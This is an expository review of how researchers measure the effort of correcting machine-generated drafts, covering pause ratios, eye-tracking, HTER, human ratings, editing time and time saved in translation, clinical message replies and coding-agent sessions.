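Some researchers measure editing effort by dividing the number of pauses by the number of words, counting every gap of at least 300 milliseconds between keystrokes as a pause. People often take up to 150 milliseconds between letters, so a much lower threshold would count ordinary typing as pauses. The researchers count pauses instead of adding up their lengths because difficult edits tend to produce clusters of short ones. Suppose two editors each correct a ten-word sentence. One pauses once for six seconds, and the other pauses six times for one second each. Both pause for six seconds in total, but their ratios are 0.1 and 0.6.

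Lacruz and colleagues tested the ratio with five students on a master's programme in Spanish translation, who each corrected 90 segments of machine-translated talks. The ratio's Pearson correlation with HTER was 0.75. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, since every extra correction gives the editor another occasion to pause, even if the correction is easy.

The results for different kinds of error are more informative. The ratio correlated at 0.56 with the rate of errors that an editor can correct only by consulting the original, and at 0.43 with the rate of errors that don't require this, such as "he drink the coffee". The correlation was 0.51 for mistranslations and 0.05 for wrong word forms. This agrees with Koponen and colleagues' finding that wrong word forms were more common in the quicker sentences.

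With a fixed threshold, a slow typist's normal rhythm may count as a series of pauses. In *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research*, Bandaru, Carl and Ren (2026) compared thresholds that adjust to the typist, such as twice the person's median gap between letters within a word. They used 478 sessions of translation from scratch, so their results may not carry over fully to post-editing. Their statistical analysis suggested that the gaps fall into three groups, which they interpret as fluent typing, brief unintended halts and deliberate stops. If they are right, a single cut-off such as 300 milliseconds mixes at least two of these groups.

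A more basic limitation of the pause-to-word ratio is that it shows almost nothing about how hard it was to decide that a sentence needed no correction, though it can show that a correction was hard to make. Someone who spends 40 seconds checking a twenty-word sentence and then approves it without pressing a key in the text has made at most one long pause. The ratio is then no higher than 0.05, while the median in Lacruz and colleagues' experiment was 0.43.

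### Eye movements

Eye-tracking can record this checking by following the editor's gaze and measuring fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. Researchers generally take longer fixations as a sign of greater mental effort. They can also measure separately how long the editor looks at the original and the translation, and see when the editor rereads.

Fixations and pauses agree only moderately. Bandaru and colleagues calculated, for each session, how long a fixation had to be before it probably reflected deliberate thought, and compared these fixation thresholds with their pause thresholds. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.43. The two measures may reflect different parts of the work, so a study that uses only one may miss some of the effort.

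Mental effort can also fall without any saving in time. In Wang's experiment, 30 postgraduate students translated English texts into Chinese, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting Google's machine translation. Correcting the machine translation was significantly faster only for specialised texts, but it significantly reduced mental effort for both specialised and general texts. In an eye-tracking study with 25 professionals and 27 students, Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) found no significant difference in editing time between neural machine translation and the older statistical kind. Eye fixations were shorter with the neural output, but apparently not significantly.

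A draft that makes the work less tiring without making it faster is still useful, but a company that records only words per hour would miss that benefit.

### Better drafts and editing time

With older translation systems, better drafts took less time to edit. In 2016, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn tested nine statistical translation systems that they had deliberately degraded by different amounts. For each extra point of BLEU, an automatic quality score, editing took 0.16 seconds less per word, or 3 to 4%.

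Zouhar and colleagues ran a similar test with 13 neural English-to-Czech translation systems. Fifteen professional editors worked on news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. The table gives results for five of the systems, for the hidden human translation and for translation from scratch. Similarity is the overlap in short character sequences between the draft and the edited version, so a higher value means less editing.

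| Starting text | Similarity | Seconds per word | Of which think time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.90 | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| System M08 | 0.77 | 4.10 | 0.55 |
| Google | 0.80 | 4.52 | 0.96 |
| System M01 (lowest BLEU) | 0.65 | 5.13 | 0.97 |
| No draft | 0.23 | 6.00 | 0.72 |
| System M10 | 0.77 | 6.45 | 2.31 |
| System M11 | 0.80 | 8.01 | 1.63 |

Editors changed the better systems' drafts less, but they did not reliably finish sooner. M11's output was among the least edited and took 8.01 seconds per word, while M01's was the most heavily edited and took 5.13. Across the 13 systems, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.2 between similarity and time, with less-edited drafts tending to take slightly longer. Editing was slower than translating from scratch for six systems, although for one of them the difference was only 0.02 seconds.

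M08 and M10 are versions of the same model, saved at slightly different points late in its training. Editors changed their drafts by the same amount, but M10's took 57% longer. A real difference that large between near-identical systems is hard to believe, so the gap probably comes from the study's design. Each editor saw every document once, in a version from a different system, so a system's average comes from eight documents, all edited by different people. If M10's longest document went to a slow editor, M10's average would go up. M11's average has the same weakness, so it isn't good evidence that M11's good drafts slowed people down.

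A second stage of the experiment supports this reading. Seventeen other professionals reviewed the edited texts, and Zouhar and colleagues slipped M11's raw output in among them. The reviewers spent 3.96 seconds per word on it, half as long as the first group, and changed it much less (a similarity of 0.92 instead of 0.80). Their instructions were to correct only true errors, not matters of preference. The draft was the same in both stages, so the difference must come from the people and how they understood their task.

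The estimated effect of quality was just as unstable. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more per word among all 13 systems, but 0.514 seconds less among the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues advise companies not to expect small improvements in automatic scores to shorten editing much. That seems sensible, though data this noisy can't rule out a moderate reduction in editing time.

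### When edits become rare

Time savings should shrink as drafts improve, because the editor still has to check every word. Suppose that checking takes one second per word and each correction takes five seconds. A 100-word draft with 20 corrections then takes 200 seconds, and halving the corrections saves 25% of that time. A draft of the same length with four corrections takes 120 seconds, and halving the corrections saves about 8%, although the edit distance falls by half in both cases.

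In practice, the time and effort spent on checking may not stay constant. Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fluent machine translations can take more mental effort to edit and lead to more editing mistakes. An editor who has found nothing wrong in ten sentences might also start to skim, which would reduce editing time only because the checking was less careful.

If checking makes up more of the work, edit distance should become a poorer guide to time. Studies of earlier systems partly support this. According to Terribile, O'Brien (2011) and Moorkens and colleagues (2015) found good or strong correlations between speed and edit distance with statistical machine translation, while Cumbreño and Aranberri (2021) found only weak ones with neural translation. But Macken, Prou and Tezcan (2020) compared both kinds and found the correlation at least as strong for neural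 output. These studies involved different editors, languages and texts, so they can't settle the question.

Edit distance also becomes less useful for comparing systems when they are all good. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 13 systems had similarity scores between 0.77 and 0.80. Even the human translation scored only 0.90, so the measure partly reflects how willing editors are to change text that another professional has written.

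Sarti and colleagues show how much that willingness can vary. Editors corrected drafts from a single neural system. Without highlighting, the Italian editors changed 5% of the characters and the Dutch editors 14%. Other Italian editors, who saw the same drafts with possible errors highlighted, changed between 12% and 16%. Some of the extra edits may have been improvements. But the highlighting more than doubled the edit rate even though the drafts were the same, and the difference between two good systems may be much smaller. The choice to leave a segment unedited also depended strongly on the editor.

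Most of this evidence comes from dedicated translation systems. Experiments comparing them with large language models have so far been small, with mixed results on effort. A larger test would need to have the same people edit drafts from several models, with enough text per person to separate the model's effect from the editor's. It would also need to record checking that produces no edits. Such checking may be an even larger part of the work outside translation, where the editor has no source text to compare with the draft. For example, a doctor reviewing a drafted reply about eye drops may have to open the patient's record to confirm a dose that turns out to be correct.

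## Do ratings or edits track real effort better?

To compare two measures, researchers need to check both against a criterion, a standard they accept as correct. Much of the disagreement among studies of edits and ratings comes from their use of different criteria. The earliest studies used people's judgments of quality as the criterion and measured how well edit counts matched them.

### Edit counts against two judges

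Snover and colleagues tested HTER on translations of 100 Arabic sentences by two systems, one of the best and one of the weaker entrants in a 2004 evaluation. Two judges had scored every translation for fluency and for how well it conveyed the meaning. Four editors who worked only in English then corrected the translations, using reference texts to learn what the Arabic meant.

HTER's Pearson correlation with the judges' average score was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for TER against a single independent reference. (The correlations are negative, but most of these studies report only their size.) HTER also correlated more strongly with each judge (0.51 and 0.58) than the judges did with each other (0.48). Snover and colleagues concluded that human judges should correct the drafts and count the errors instead of scoring the translations.

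The judges' low agreement only weakly supports that conclusion. It shows that one person's rating is noisy, and a researcher can reduce the noise by averaging ratings from more people.

A bigger problem is that the researchers coached the editors in how to keep the edit count low. They did this because editors with no incentive to find the nearest correct version might paste a reference text over the draft, which would make HTER far too high. But the resulting count measures how close the draft is to a correct version, not how much work editing it would ordinarily take. The editors took three to seven minutes per sentence, whereas translating a 25-word segment from scratch took about two and a half minutes in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment. The texts and methods differed, but finding the shortest correction can apparently take longer than writing a new translation.

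The editors also tended to edit the drafts too little. When other people checked the corrected sentences, they changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips such as errors in verb agreement, and the average HTER rose. By contrast, Terribile warns that agencies that pay by edit distance may encourage deliberate over-editing.

### The case for ratings

In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers had trusted HTER too much on the strength of Snover and colleagues' small experiment ten years earlier. It covered one language pair and two systems from opposite ends of the scale, which can exaggerate a correlation because almost any measure will separate very good translations from very bad ones. Snover and colleagues' own analysis partly answers this objection, since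 they found no significant difference when they looked at one system at a time. The objection to coaching is harder to answer, because the study trained the editors to improve only HTER and then compared HTER with other ways of scoring the same corrections.

Graham and colleagues repeated the test with translations from 131 systems in nine language pairs. Their criterion was direct assessment, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how adequately a translation expresses the meaning of a reference text. They hired raters online and dropped those who couldn't reliably tell a translation from a deliberately damaged copy of it. They adjusted for how harsh each rater was and averaged 15 to 80 ratings for each translation. Volunteers corrected the translations without coaching but were told to make as few changes as possible.

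HTER's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English to German to 0.78 for German to English, and it was below 0.6 for three of the nine pairs. Some of the spread may be chance, because several pairs had only 70 translations, and in a sample that small a true correlation of 0.6 can easily come out anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.73. But the average across the nine pairs was 0.64, almost the same as Snover and colleagues' 0.63. Averaging about twenty raters instead of two should have removed most of the noise in the ratings, so noisy raters can't be the main reason the two measures disagree.

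Graham and colleagues looked at translations that had an HTER of zero but low ratings, using an English-to-Spanish dataset from an earlier competition. In one example, the original sentence was "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought". Raters gave the machine's version 43%. It was ungrammatical, so its HTER should have been above zero, but the editor left it alone. In another example, a system translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" ("a simple man"). The editor rightly accepted this, but the raters saw only the reference text, which had "sincero" ("sincere"), and wrongly gave the translation 43%.

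That second kind of error seems to be uncommon. For Russian to English, Graham and colleagues collected another set of ratings against references that two people had made by correcting each draft, keeping as close to its wording as possible. Few drafts scored much higher against these references, whereas many would have if the usual references had been lowering the scores of good translations.

The choice of criterion can also decide who wins a competition. Graham and colleagues re-scored 17 entries from the same competition, which asked programs to predict how good a translation was, by comparing the predictions with ratings instead of HTER. The program that had come first with HTER came second, and the one that had come fifth came first. They describe the rankings as diverging considerably, but the same seven programs filled the top seven places both times, the bottom four did not change,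 and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.91. Someone could have used either criterion to weed out bad programs, but the choice would have changed which program they picked as the best.

They recommended direct assessment as the standard for such competitions. It has no automatic component, and repeated ratings of the same sentences give similar averages.

### Editing time as the criterion

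Scarton and colleagues replied that this argument is circular. Graham and colleagues had faulted HTER for not matching ratings closely enough, which matters only if HTER should match ratings. Scarton and colleagues argued that when someone is going to correct a translation, the criterion should be how long the correction takes.

They had direct assessments for the 1,047 Spanish segments that their five translators corrected, so they could compare both kinds of measure with editing time. The table's middle column shows Spearman correlations with seconds per word, averaged over the five translators. The right-hand column shows a score they devised for a manager who has ranked the segments from easiest to hardest and wants to send the easy ones to less experienced staff. To calculate it, they split the ranking in two at every possible place, divided the time per word for the easier part by that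 for the harder part, and averaged the results. A random ranking would score about 1.

| Ranking by | Correlation with time | Easier part ÷ harder part |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Ratings (direct assessment) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| TER against an independent reference | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Editing time itself | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Edits clearly tracked effort better than ratings here, and ratings clearly did better than automatic comparison with an independent reference. The gap between edits and ratings was wide among the 500 segments that were quickest to edit, and narrower among the 500 slowest. Scarton and colleagues suggest that when a translation is very bad, the amount of meaning that survives is a better guide to editing time. If so, ratings should do worse as systems improve, because more drafts will be quick to edit. But the 41 systems in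 this dataset date from 2008 to 2012, so we can't tell from it how either measure would do on recent output.

### Predicting someone else's time

The comparison favours edits because the number of edits and the time spent both depend on what the editor decides to change, and editors can decide differently about the same draft. Suppose one editor dislikes an acceptable sentence and rewrites it, making twelve edits in a minute, while a colleague approves it unchanged after fifteen seconds. The edit counts reflect the difference in time, but a rating of the sentence can't, since it is the same number whoever does the editing.

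Scarton and colleagues ran a second test that removes this advantage. They compared the HTER from one translator's corrections with the average time the other four spent on the same segments, then repeated this for each translator. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five results.

| Measure | Correlation with the same translator's time | Correlation with the other four's time |
|---|---|---|
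| Keystrokes per character | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| HTER | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Ratings | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Editing time | 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.63 |

Averaged over the five translators, HTER's correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.57, while that of the ratings rises from 0.44 to 0.53 because the average time of four people is steadier than one person's. Ratings did better than HTER for two of the five translators. Scarton and colleagues describe measures based on post-editing as better in most cases, which is true, but HTER's average lead is now so small that it could easily disappear with five different translators.

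The bottom row gives a rough upper limit on how well any measure taken from one translator can predict the others' times. Even the translator's own time predicts them at only about 0.6. The translator's keystrokes predict them nearly as well, so the remaining error comes mostly from differences between translators.

Ratings also had an advantage because each one averages the opinions of about fifteen people or more, while each HTER score comes from a single editor. An average of several editors' HTER scores would probably correlate better with a new editor's time, though Scarton and colleagues don't report that test. It would also raise the cost, since the editors were professionals and the raters only had to compare two sentences in Spanish.

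Edits are a better measure than ratings for an agency that wants to know how hard a particular translator worked on a particular job (middle column). For someone judging the draft by how much work it would give the next person (right column), the evidence shows little difference between the two.

### Choosing a criterion

Edits and ratings each do better when judged by their own side's criterion, so neither result settles which is more valid. Researchers can also switch criteria without noticing. Scarton and colleagues give the example of Bentivogli and colleagues, who in 2018 compared HTER with a version that uses several corrected texts. Bentivogli's team concluded that the new version was a better proxy for post-editing effort, but their evidence was that it correlated more highly with ratings.

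The choice between ratings and edits can depend on who will use the draft. Scarton and colleagues follow an old distinction in translation research between texts for publication, which someone will correct, and texts that readers use uncorrected to get the gist. Editing time can't be the criterion for the second kind, but a rating of how much meaning came through is close to what the reader cares about.

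For drafts that people do edit, time seems the better criterion, but like edit counts, it misses faults the editor doesn't notice. When the editor left the "Mexican" sentence alone, the HTER was zero and the editing was presumably quick, so both measures would have wrongly suggested that the sentence was fine. Only the raters noticed the fault. A high correlation between edits and time is therefore partly due to both depending on which faults the editor noticed.

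None of these comparisons includes the time the work would have taken without a draft, so none can show whether the drafts saved time.

### What people expect to edit

A rater could try to predict the editing effort directly instead of scoring quality. *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* (Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) reports how well this worked in the experiment where translators marked sentences red, amber or green at least two weeks before editing them. Six experienced translators judged 80 segments from Wikipedia's pages on Paraguay and Bolivia, translated into Brazilian Portuguese by Microsoft's Bing. Four of the six later edited the segments while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze.

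The six translators all chose the same colour for only 13 of the 80 segments. Their average prediction was more useful than this suggests, as these Spearman correlations show:

| Measure | Correlation with editing time | Correlation with TER |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Number of eye fixations | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| TER (draft against edited version) | 0.52 | – |

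The translators' predictions matched how much they edited more closely than how long they took. Moorkens and colleagues acknowledge that the rating categories may have encouraged this, because they were worded mainly in terms of how much editing a segment needed. Even so, predictions from reading alone correlated with editing time almost as well as the actual edits did (0.49 against 0.52). The researchers had altered seven segments by hand to increase the number of poor ones, which probably raised all the correlations somewhat.

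The predictions worked about equally well for other people. Translation students later edited the same segments, and the translators' average prediction correlated with the students' time at 0.49 when the students couldn't see the colours. Predicted effort therefore seems to reflect the draft and not just the habits of the person predicting. Individual predictions can still be far off. The translators rated a passage on Bolivia's main industries and mineral wealth green, but the students took 55 seconds over it, nearly twice the average for green segments in that text.

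Moorkens and colleagues consider predicted effort an inefficient basis for training software to estimate translation quality, and recommend using records of actual editing instead. That seems right for a translation agency, which collects such records anyway. The experiment is less decisive about which measure is more accurate, since four editors and 80 segments are too few to distinguish 0.49 from 0.52.

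Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, studied sentences where the amount of editing translators predicted differed from the amount actually done. Three professional translators had scored English-to-Spanish machine translations from 1 (translate again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing needed), with the points between defined by the percentage of the text that needed changing. Koponen compared 37 segments that the translators expected to need heavy editing, but which had a TER of 33% or less, with 37 segments of similar TER that had good scores.

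The segments with poor scores were about twice as long, averaging 40 words and punctuation marks compared with 19 in the other group. Editors changed almost the same share of the words in both groups (23% and 21%), but they moved more of them in the long segments (24% compared with 15%). Some long segments contained a sound passage next to a garbled one, and the garbled part may have lowered the translators' opinion of the whole segment.

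Koponen attributes the low scores to mental effort that TER doesn't measure, because long sentences are hard to understand and plan changes to. The translators may instead have judged the number of words to change rather than the percentage. Changing 23% of a 40-word segment means changing about nine words, while changing 21% of a 19-word segment means changing four. Without editing times from the study, we can't tell which explanation is right. Length may also matter less than it appears, since Moorkens and colleagues found that their red, amber and green segments were of similar length.

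The opposite cases, 35 segments with good scores that editors had changed heavily (a TER of 45% or more), are more persuasive. Koponen found that they had more corrections to word forms, such as adjective endings, and fewer word replacements than similarly edited segments with poor scores. The translators evidently thought that wrong endings were easy to fix. A later timing study by Koponen, Aziz and others supports this view, because wrong word forms were more common in the sentences that were quicker to edit. In these cases, the scores seem to have tracked real effort better than the edit count did.

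In other cases, nobody could have predicted the edits from the draft. For example, one editor added a conversion from miles per hour to kilometres per hour that was in neither the original nor the translation.

### Text from language models

Edits and ratings agree much less in creative writing than in translation, where there is an original to be faithful to. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging about 200 words each, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. After editing each paragraph, the writer scored the quality of the original from 1 to 10. The Pearson correlation between this score and the character-level Levenshtein distance was −0.31, so a linear fit would explain about 10% of the variation in editing.

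That is surprisingly low, because the same person supplied both numbers within minutes. Average edits clearly fell as scores rose, from 10.2 for paragraphs with a score of 2 to 2.4 for those with a score of 10, but individual paragraphs varied widely around this trend.

Differences between writers probably account for part of the scatter. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores for each writer's harshness. They don't describe adjusting for how heavily each writer edits, which also varied. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Pooling heavy and light editors weakens the correlation even if each of them edits bad paragraphs more than good ones.

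Ratings and edits may also reflect different faults. Writers corrected fewer clichés and awkward phrases in the paragraphs they rated highly, but they cut redundant explanation and added missing detail about as often in high-rated paragraphs as in low-rated ones. Added detail can raise the edit distance a lot, because every new character counts. A writer who likes a paragraph and adds two sentences may have a larger edit distance than one who dislikes a paragraph and replaces its worst phrase.

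Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't report editing time for each paragraph, so their data can't show whether the scores or the edits tracked effort more closely. The data do show that the two measures aren't interchangeable. A developer choosing the best of several stories by the amount of editing would often pick a different story from one using the writers' scores.

The experts who rate a language model's output often aren't the people who have to work with it. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) studied automatic comments on essays by nearly 2,000 university students learning English. Each comment highlighted an error and explained how to fix it, and the students had to make the change themselves. They could also like or dislike each comment. Experienced teachers separately rated a sample of the comments.

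The teachers' average quality score was 4.12 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for those they disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coyne and colleagues suggest that teachers and students were judging different things. That may be true, but students gave only 597 responses to the almost 20,000 comments they viewed, and 92% were likes. With so few dislikes, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between students' ratings and teachers' scores.

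The comparison between systems is more informative. One system filled in fixed templates, and the other two used GPT-4o to write the comments. Among comments students saw, teachers rated the template comments 3.46 on average and those from the GPT-4o systems 4.45 and 4.57. Only 41% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with nearly all of the others. Yet 90% of students' responses to the template comments were likes, compared with 95% and 93% for the GPT-4o systems. Perhaps students wanted the correction and cared little about the explanation, or perhaps most people who bother to click a button click "like". The time students spent revising would help to decide between these possibilities, but Coyne and colleagues didn't measure it.

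### Satisfaction, preference and speed

People can also misjudge how a tool affects their own work. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, most translators said that highlighting possible errors hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the records suggest otherwise. Highlighting led the Italian editors to make many more changes, and it also reduced the number of critical errors. Some translators called the highlights a distraction, and the highlights may have annoyed them while still affecting their work.

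van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, tested a newer form of this help with professional translators, using a language model to highlight errors and adding suggested corrections. Satisfaction and speed came apart there too. A company that chose its editing tools by survey could therefore end up with ones that staff like but that don't make them faster.

The same problem affects preferences, which developers often use to compare language models. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers' preferences matched their productivity. The 243 participants, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone. The others used one of seven models, either for code suggestions as they typed or for answers in a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether the finished code worked.

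Mozannar and colleagues found that models with better scores on standard coding tests made programmers more productive, mainly by reducing the time per task, although large differences in scores didn't always lead to large time savings. Programmers' preferences, measured by how often they accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, were less informative. Both measures correlated with how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not reliably with how well they performed.

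The models are long out of date, but the result is a reason for caution about edit-based measures as well as preferences. Programmers accept a suggestion unchanged, so an edit count at that moment would be zero. If a programmer accepts ten lines and then spends five minutes finding a bug in them, that count would still treat the suggestion as a success. To measure the extra effort, a researcher would have to track the accepted lines until the code passes its tests.

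Accepting a suggestion also differs from choosing between two complete answers, which is what developers usually ask people to do. None of these studies had people choose between two drafts and then timed the editing of both, and such comparisons seem to be scarce. They are hard to run because anyone who has corrected one draft already knows what to write when they open the other. Different people would have to edit each draft, and a fast editor could then make the worse draft look better.

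## Whether the draft saved any work

Comparing two drafts, however fairly, can't show whether either one saves work. For that, a researcher needs to know how long the same job would have taken without a draft, to the same standard:

saving = time without the draft − (reading + checking + editing + later repair)

Edit distance estimates only the time spent editing. Translation software also times reading and checking, but its timer stops when the editor approves the text. Faults that get through can take more time later, as when a doctor has to send a second message to a patient confused by the first. The time the job would have taken without the draft is the hardest to measure, because one person can't do the same job both with and without it.

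The standard matters because a draft can change what the editor produces. If a doctor would have typed one line but sends three paragraphs because the draft included them, the formula compares two different replies. The patient might prefer the longer one or find it tiresome, and timing the doctor won't show which.

### Drafts that nobody keeps

Suppose a doctor needs 150 seconds to write a reply. With a usable draft, the reading, checking and editing take 120 seconds in all, which saves 30. An unusable draft costs 40 seconds to read before the doctor gives up on it and writes the reply anyway. If 58% of drafts are usable, the average saving is:

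0.58 × 30 − 0.42 × 40 = 17.4 − 16.8 = 0.6 seconds

A study that timed only the drafts doctors kept would find a saving of 30 seconds, fifty times the true average, because it would leave out the drafts that wasted the doctors' time. This selection error is easy to make with edit distance, since an abandoned draft has no edited version to compare it with.

A small change could also turn the average gain of 0.6 seconds per message into a loss. If only half the drafts were usable, the doctor would lose five seconds per message. If instead one in fifty of the usable drafts led to a mistake that took another 150 seconds to sort out, the doctor would lose about 1.1 seconds per message.

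Suppose instead that the developer makes bad drafts easier to reject, perhaps by shortening them, so that the doctor gives up on each one after 20 seconds instead of 40. The average saving rises from 0.6 seconds to 9. To get the same result by improving the usable drafts, the developer would have to cut the time each one needs by more than 14 seconds. But a score based on edits to the kept drafts would reflect only the improvement to usable drafts.

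### Translating with and without a draft

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding in advance who gets a draft. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate 112 short English documents into six languages, with three translators for each language. For every document, one of the three translated from scratch, another corrected a draft from Google Translate, and the third corrected one from mBART-50, a weaker open-source system. The translators swapped roles from document to document and couldn't choose when to use a draft. In Terribile's records, by contrast, managers had picked the jobs that seemed to suit post-editing.

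The table gives median speeds in English words per minute. The speed-ups are separate medians, so they differ from what you would calculate from the other columns.

| Target language | From scratch | Google draft | mBART-50 draft | Speed-up, Google | Speed-up, mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 84% | 10% |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 96% | 95% |
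| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 34% | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 71% | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 32% | 23% |

Drafts from both Google and mBART-50 saved translators time in all six languages. Editing effort was often a fair guide to how much time the drafts saved. Translators changed Google's drafts less than mBART-50's in every language, and Google's drafts also saved more time.

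A draft that needs more edits and takes longer to edit can still save more work. Translators edited Google's Ukrainian drafts more heavily than its drafts in any other language, and its Turkish drafts relatively little, yet the Ukrainian drafts saved more time. Translating into Ukrainian took 7.5 seconds per word from scratch and 4.9 with a draft, a saving of about 2.6 seconds. Translating into Turkish took 3.4 seconds per word from scratch and 2.4 with a draft, a saving of about 1.0.

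Whether the drafts saved a larger percentage of time for Ukrainian or Turkish depends on the analysis. The median speed-up is larger for Ukrainian, but Sarti and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between sentences and between translators. Its estimates imply that Google's drafts cut the time by about 39% for Ukrainian and 47% for Turkish. Even on those estimates, the Ukrainian drafts saved nearly twice as many seconds, because translating into Ukrainian without a draft took longer. With three translators per language, that slower pace may reflect the people rather than the language, but a slow translator still saves more time with a draft.

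Four of the 18 translators thought drafts had slowed them down, although the records showed that all 18 worked faster with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a few especially bad drafts shaped these impressions more than the average draft did.

All the translators were told to produce publishable work, but nobody assessed whether the post-edited translations were as good as those written from scratch, so one part of the formula remains unchecked. Translators left about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged. If they accepted some wording that they would have improved when translating from scratch, part of the measured saving came from lower quality.

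### Doctors who could decline the draft

Hospitals introduce drafting tools into ordinary work, where the doctor decides whether to use each draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports on 919 replies sent by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinician saw the patient's message next to a draft by GPT-4, then started either from the draft or from a blank page.

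The writers started from the draft in 58% of replies. But only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all replies, kept at least 10% of the draft, as measured by BLEU on single words.

| | Blank page | Draft, under 10% kept | Draft, 10% or more kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Seconds before starting to reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds from starting to sending | 88 | 100 | 74 |

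Clinicians took 153 seconds from opening the message to sending the answer when they kept a substantial part of the draft, and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. The four-second difference was not statistically significant. When clinicians used the draft, they spent 14 seconds less on writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin. The times for the stages don't add up to the totals, probably because the figures are medians.

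The drafts in the middle column resemble the invented doctor's unusable ones. Clinicians spent as long reading these drafts as the ones they kept, then took longer to write the reply than colleagues who had started with a blank page. The kept drafts, in the right-hand column, closely matched the sent replies, with a median of 0.86 on ROUGE, another measure of shared words. But the researchers had already set aside the drafts with the least overlap, so that median is weak evidence about the drafting tool as a whole.

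The 10% test probably misclassifies some drafts, though. BLEU, as usually calculated, penalises a text for being much shorter than the one it is compared with. If a doctor cuts a 100-word draft to 25 words, the score can fall below 0.1 even though every remaining word came from the draft. The median ROUGE score was 0.58 in the middle group and 0.16 for replies written from a blank page, so clinicians had probably shortened some of these 302 drafts rather than abandoned them.

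Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the four-second difference does not measure how much time drafts save. Clinicians presumably preferred drafts that looked good, which would make drafts seem more useful than they are on average. But they may also have started from a blank page when the answer was short and easy, which would make working without a draft look fast. Replies written from a blank page averaged 34 words, and those that began from a draft averaged 54. The two biases have opposite effects, and the study can't show which was stronger.

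Everyone in the study had a draft in front of them, even the clinicians who chose the blank page, so their 34 seconds may include time spent reading it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe two studies that made a cleaner comparison, between doctors' work before and after a hospital switched the drafts on. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that reading took longer and replying took about the same time. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in either, but doctors reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion, benefits that the formula leaves out.

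These findings are for GPT-4, an old model. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had told it not to give medical advice, which many patients were asking for. A current model without that restriction might well save time.

### Correcting by instruction

Edit distance suits work in which someone receives a finished draft and types corrections into it. Coding agents read a project's files, change them and run programs on their own. People who use them often don't correct the code themselves. They tell the agent what is wrong and let it make the change, as one of the ophthalmologists did when he told GPT-4o to remove a sentence.

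*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specified the whole task at the start. They refined the request as they went and handed some of the checking to the agent. Such a session may have no single draft and no clear point where writing ends and editing begins.

Suppose an agent writes 200 lines of code, including a new date parser, and the developer types "use the parser we already have". The agent then replaces 80 lines. Comparing the two versions shows 80 changed lines, and a keystroke log shows 30 characters. Neither number is a good measure of the developer's effort, which went into knowing that the project already had a date parser and noticing that the agent hadn't used it.

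Researchers can instead measure how much of the agent's code lasts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also cites Baumann and colleagues, who analysed 6,000 sessions and found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version. The other 56% did not necessarily all need editing. The agent may have deleted some of it while trying out approaches, which only kept the developer waiting, and some may have been removed because the developer changed their mind.

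Another option is to count the messages in which users object. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts these into corrections, rejections and reports that something still doesn't work, and treats interruptions separately. In one of its examples, a user asked an agent to update a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Edit distance would miss this failure, because the agent had not yet changed the file.

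*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) defines pushback more carefully, counting a message only if the user is reacting against the agent's work or claims. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts, but giving the next instruction, answering the agent's question or adding information the agent could not have had does not. This separates the agent's mistakes from the ordinary progress of a conversation, which neither a line count nor a survival rate can do.

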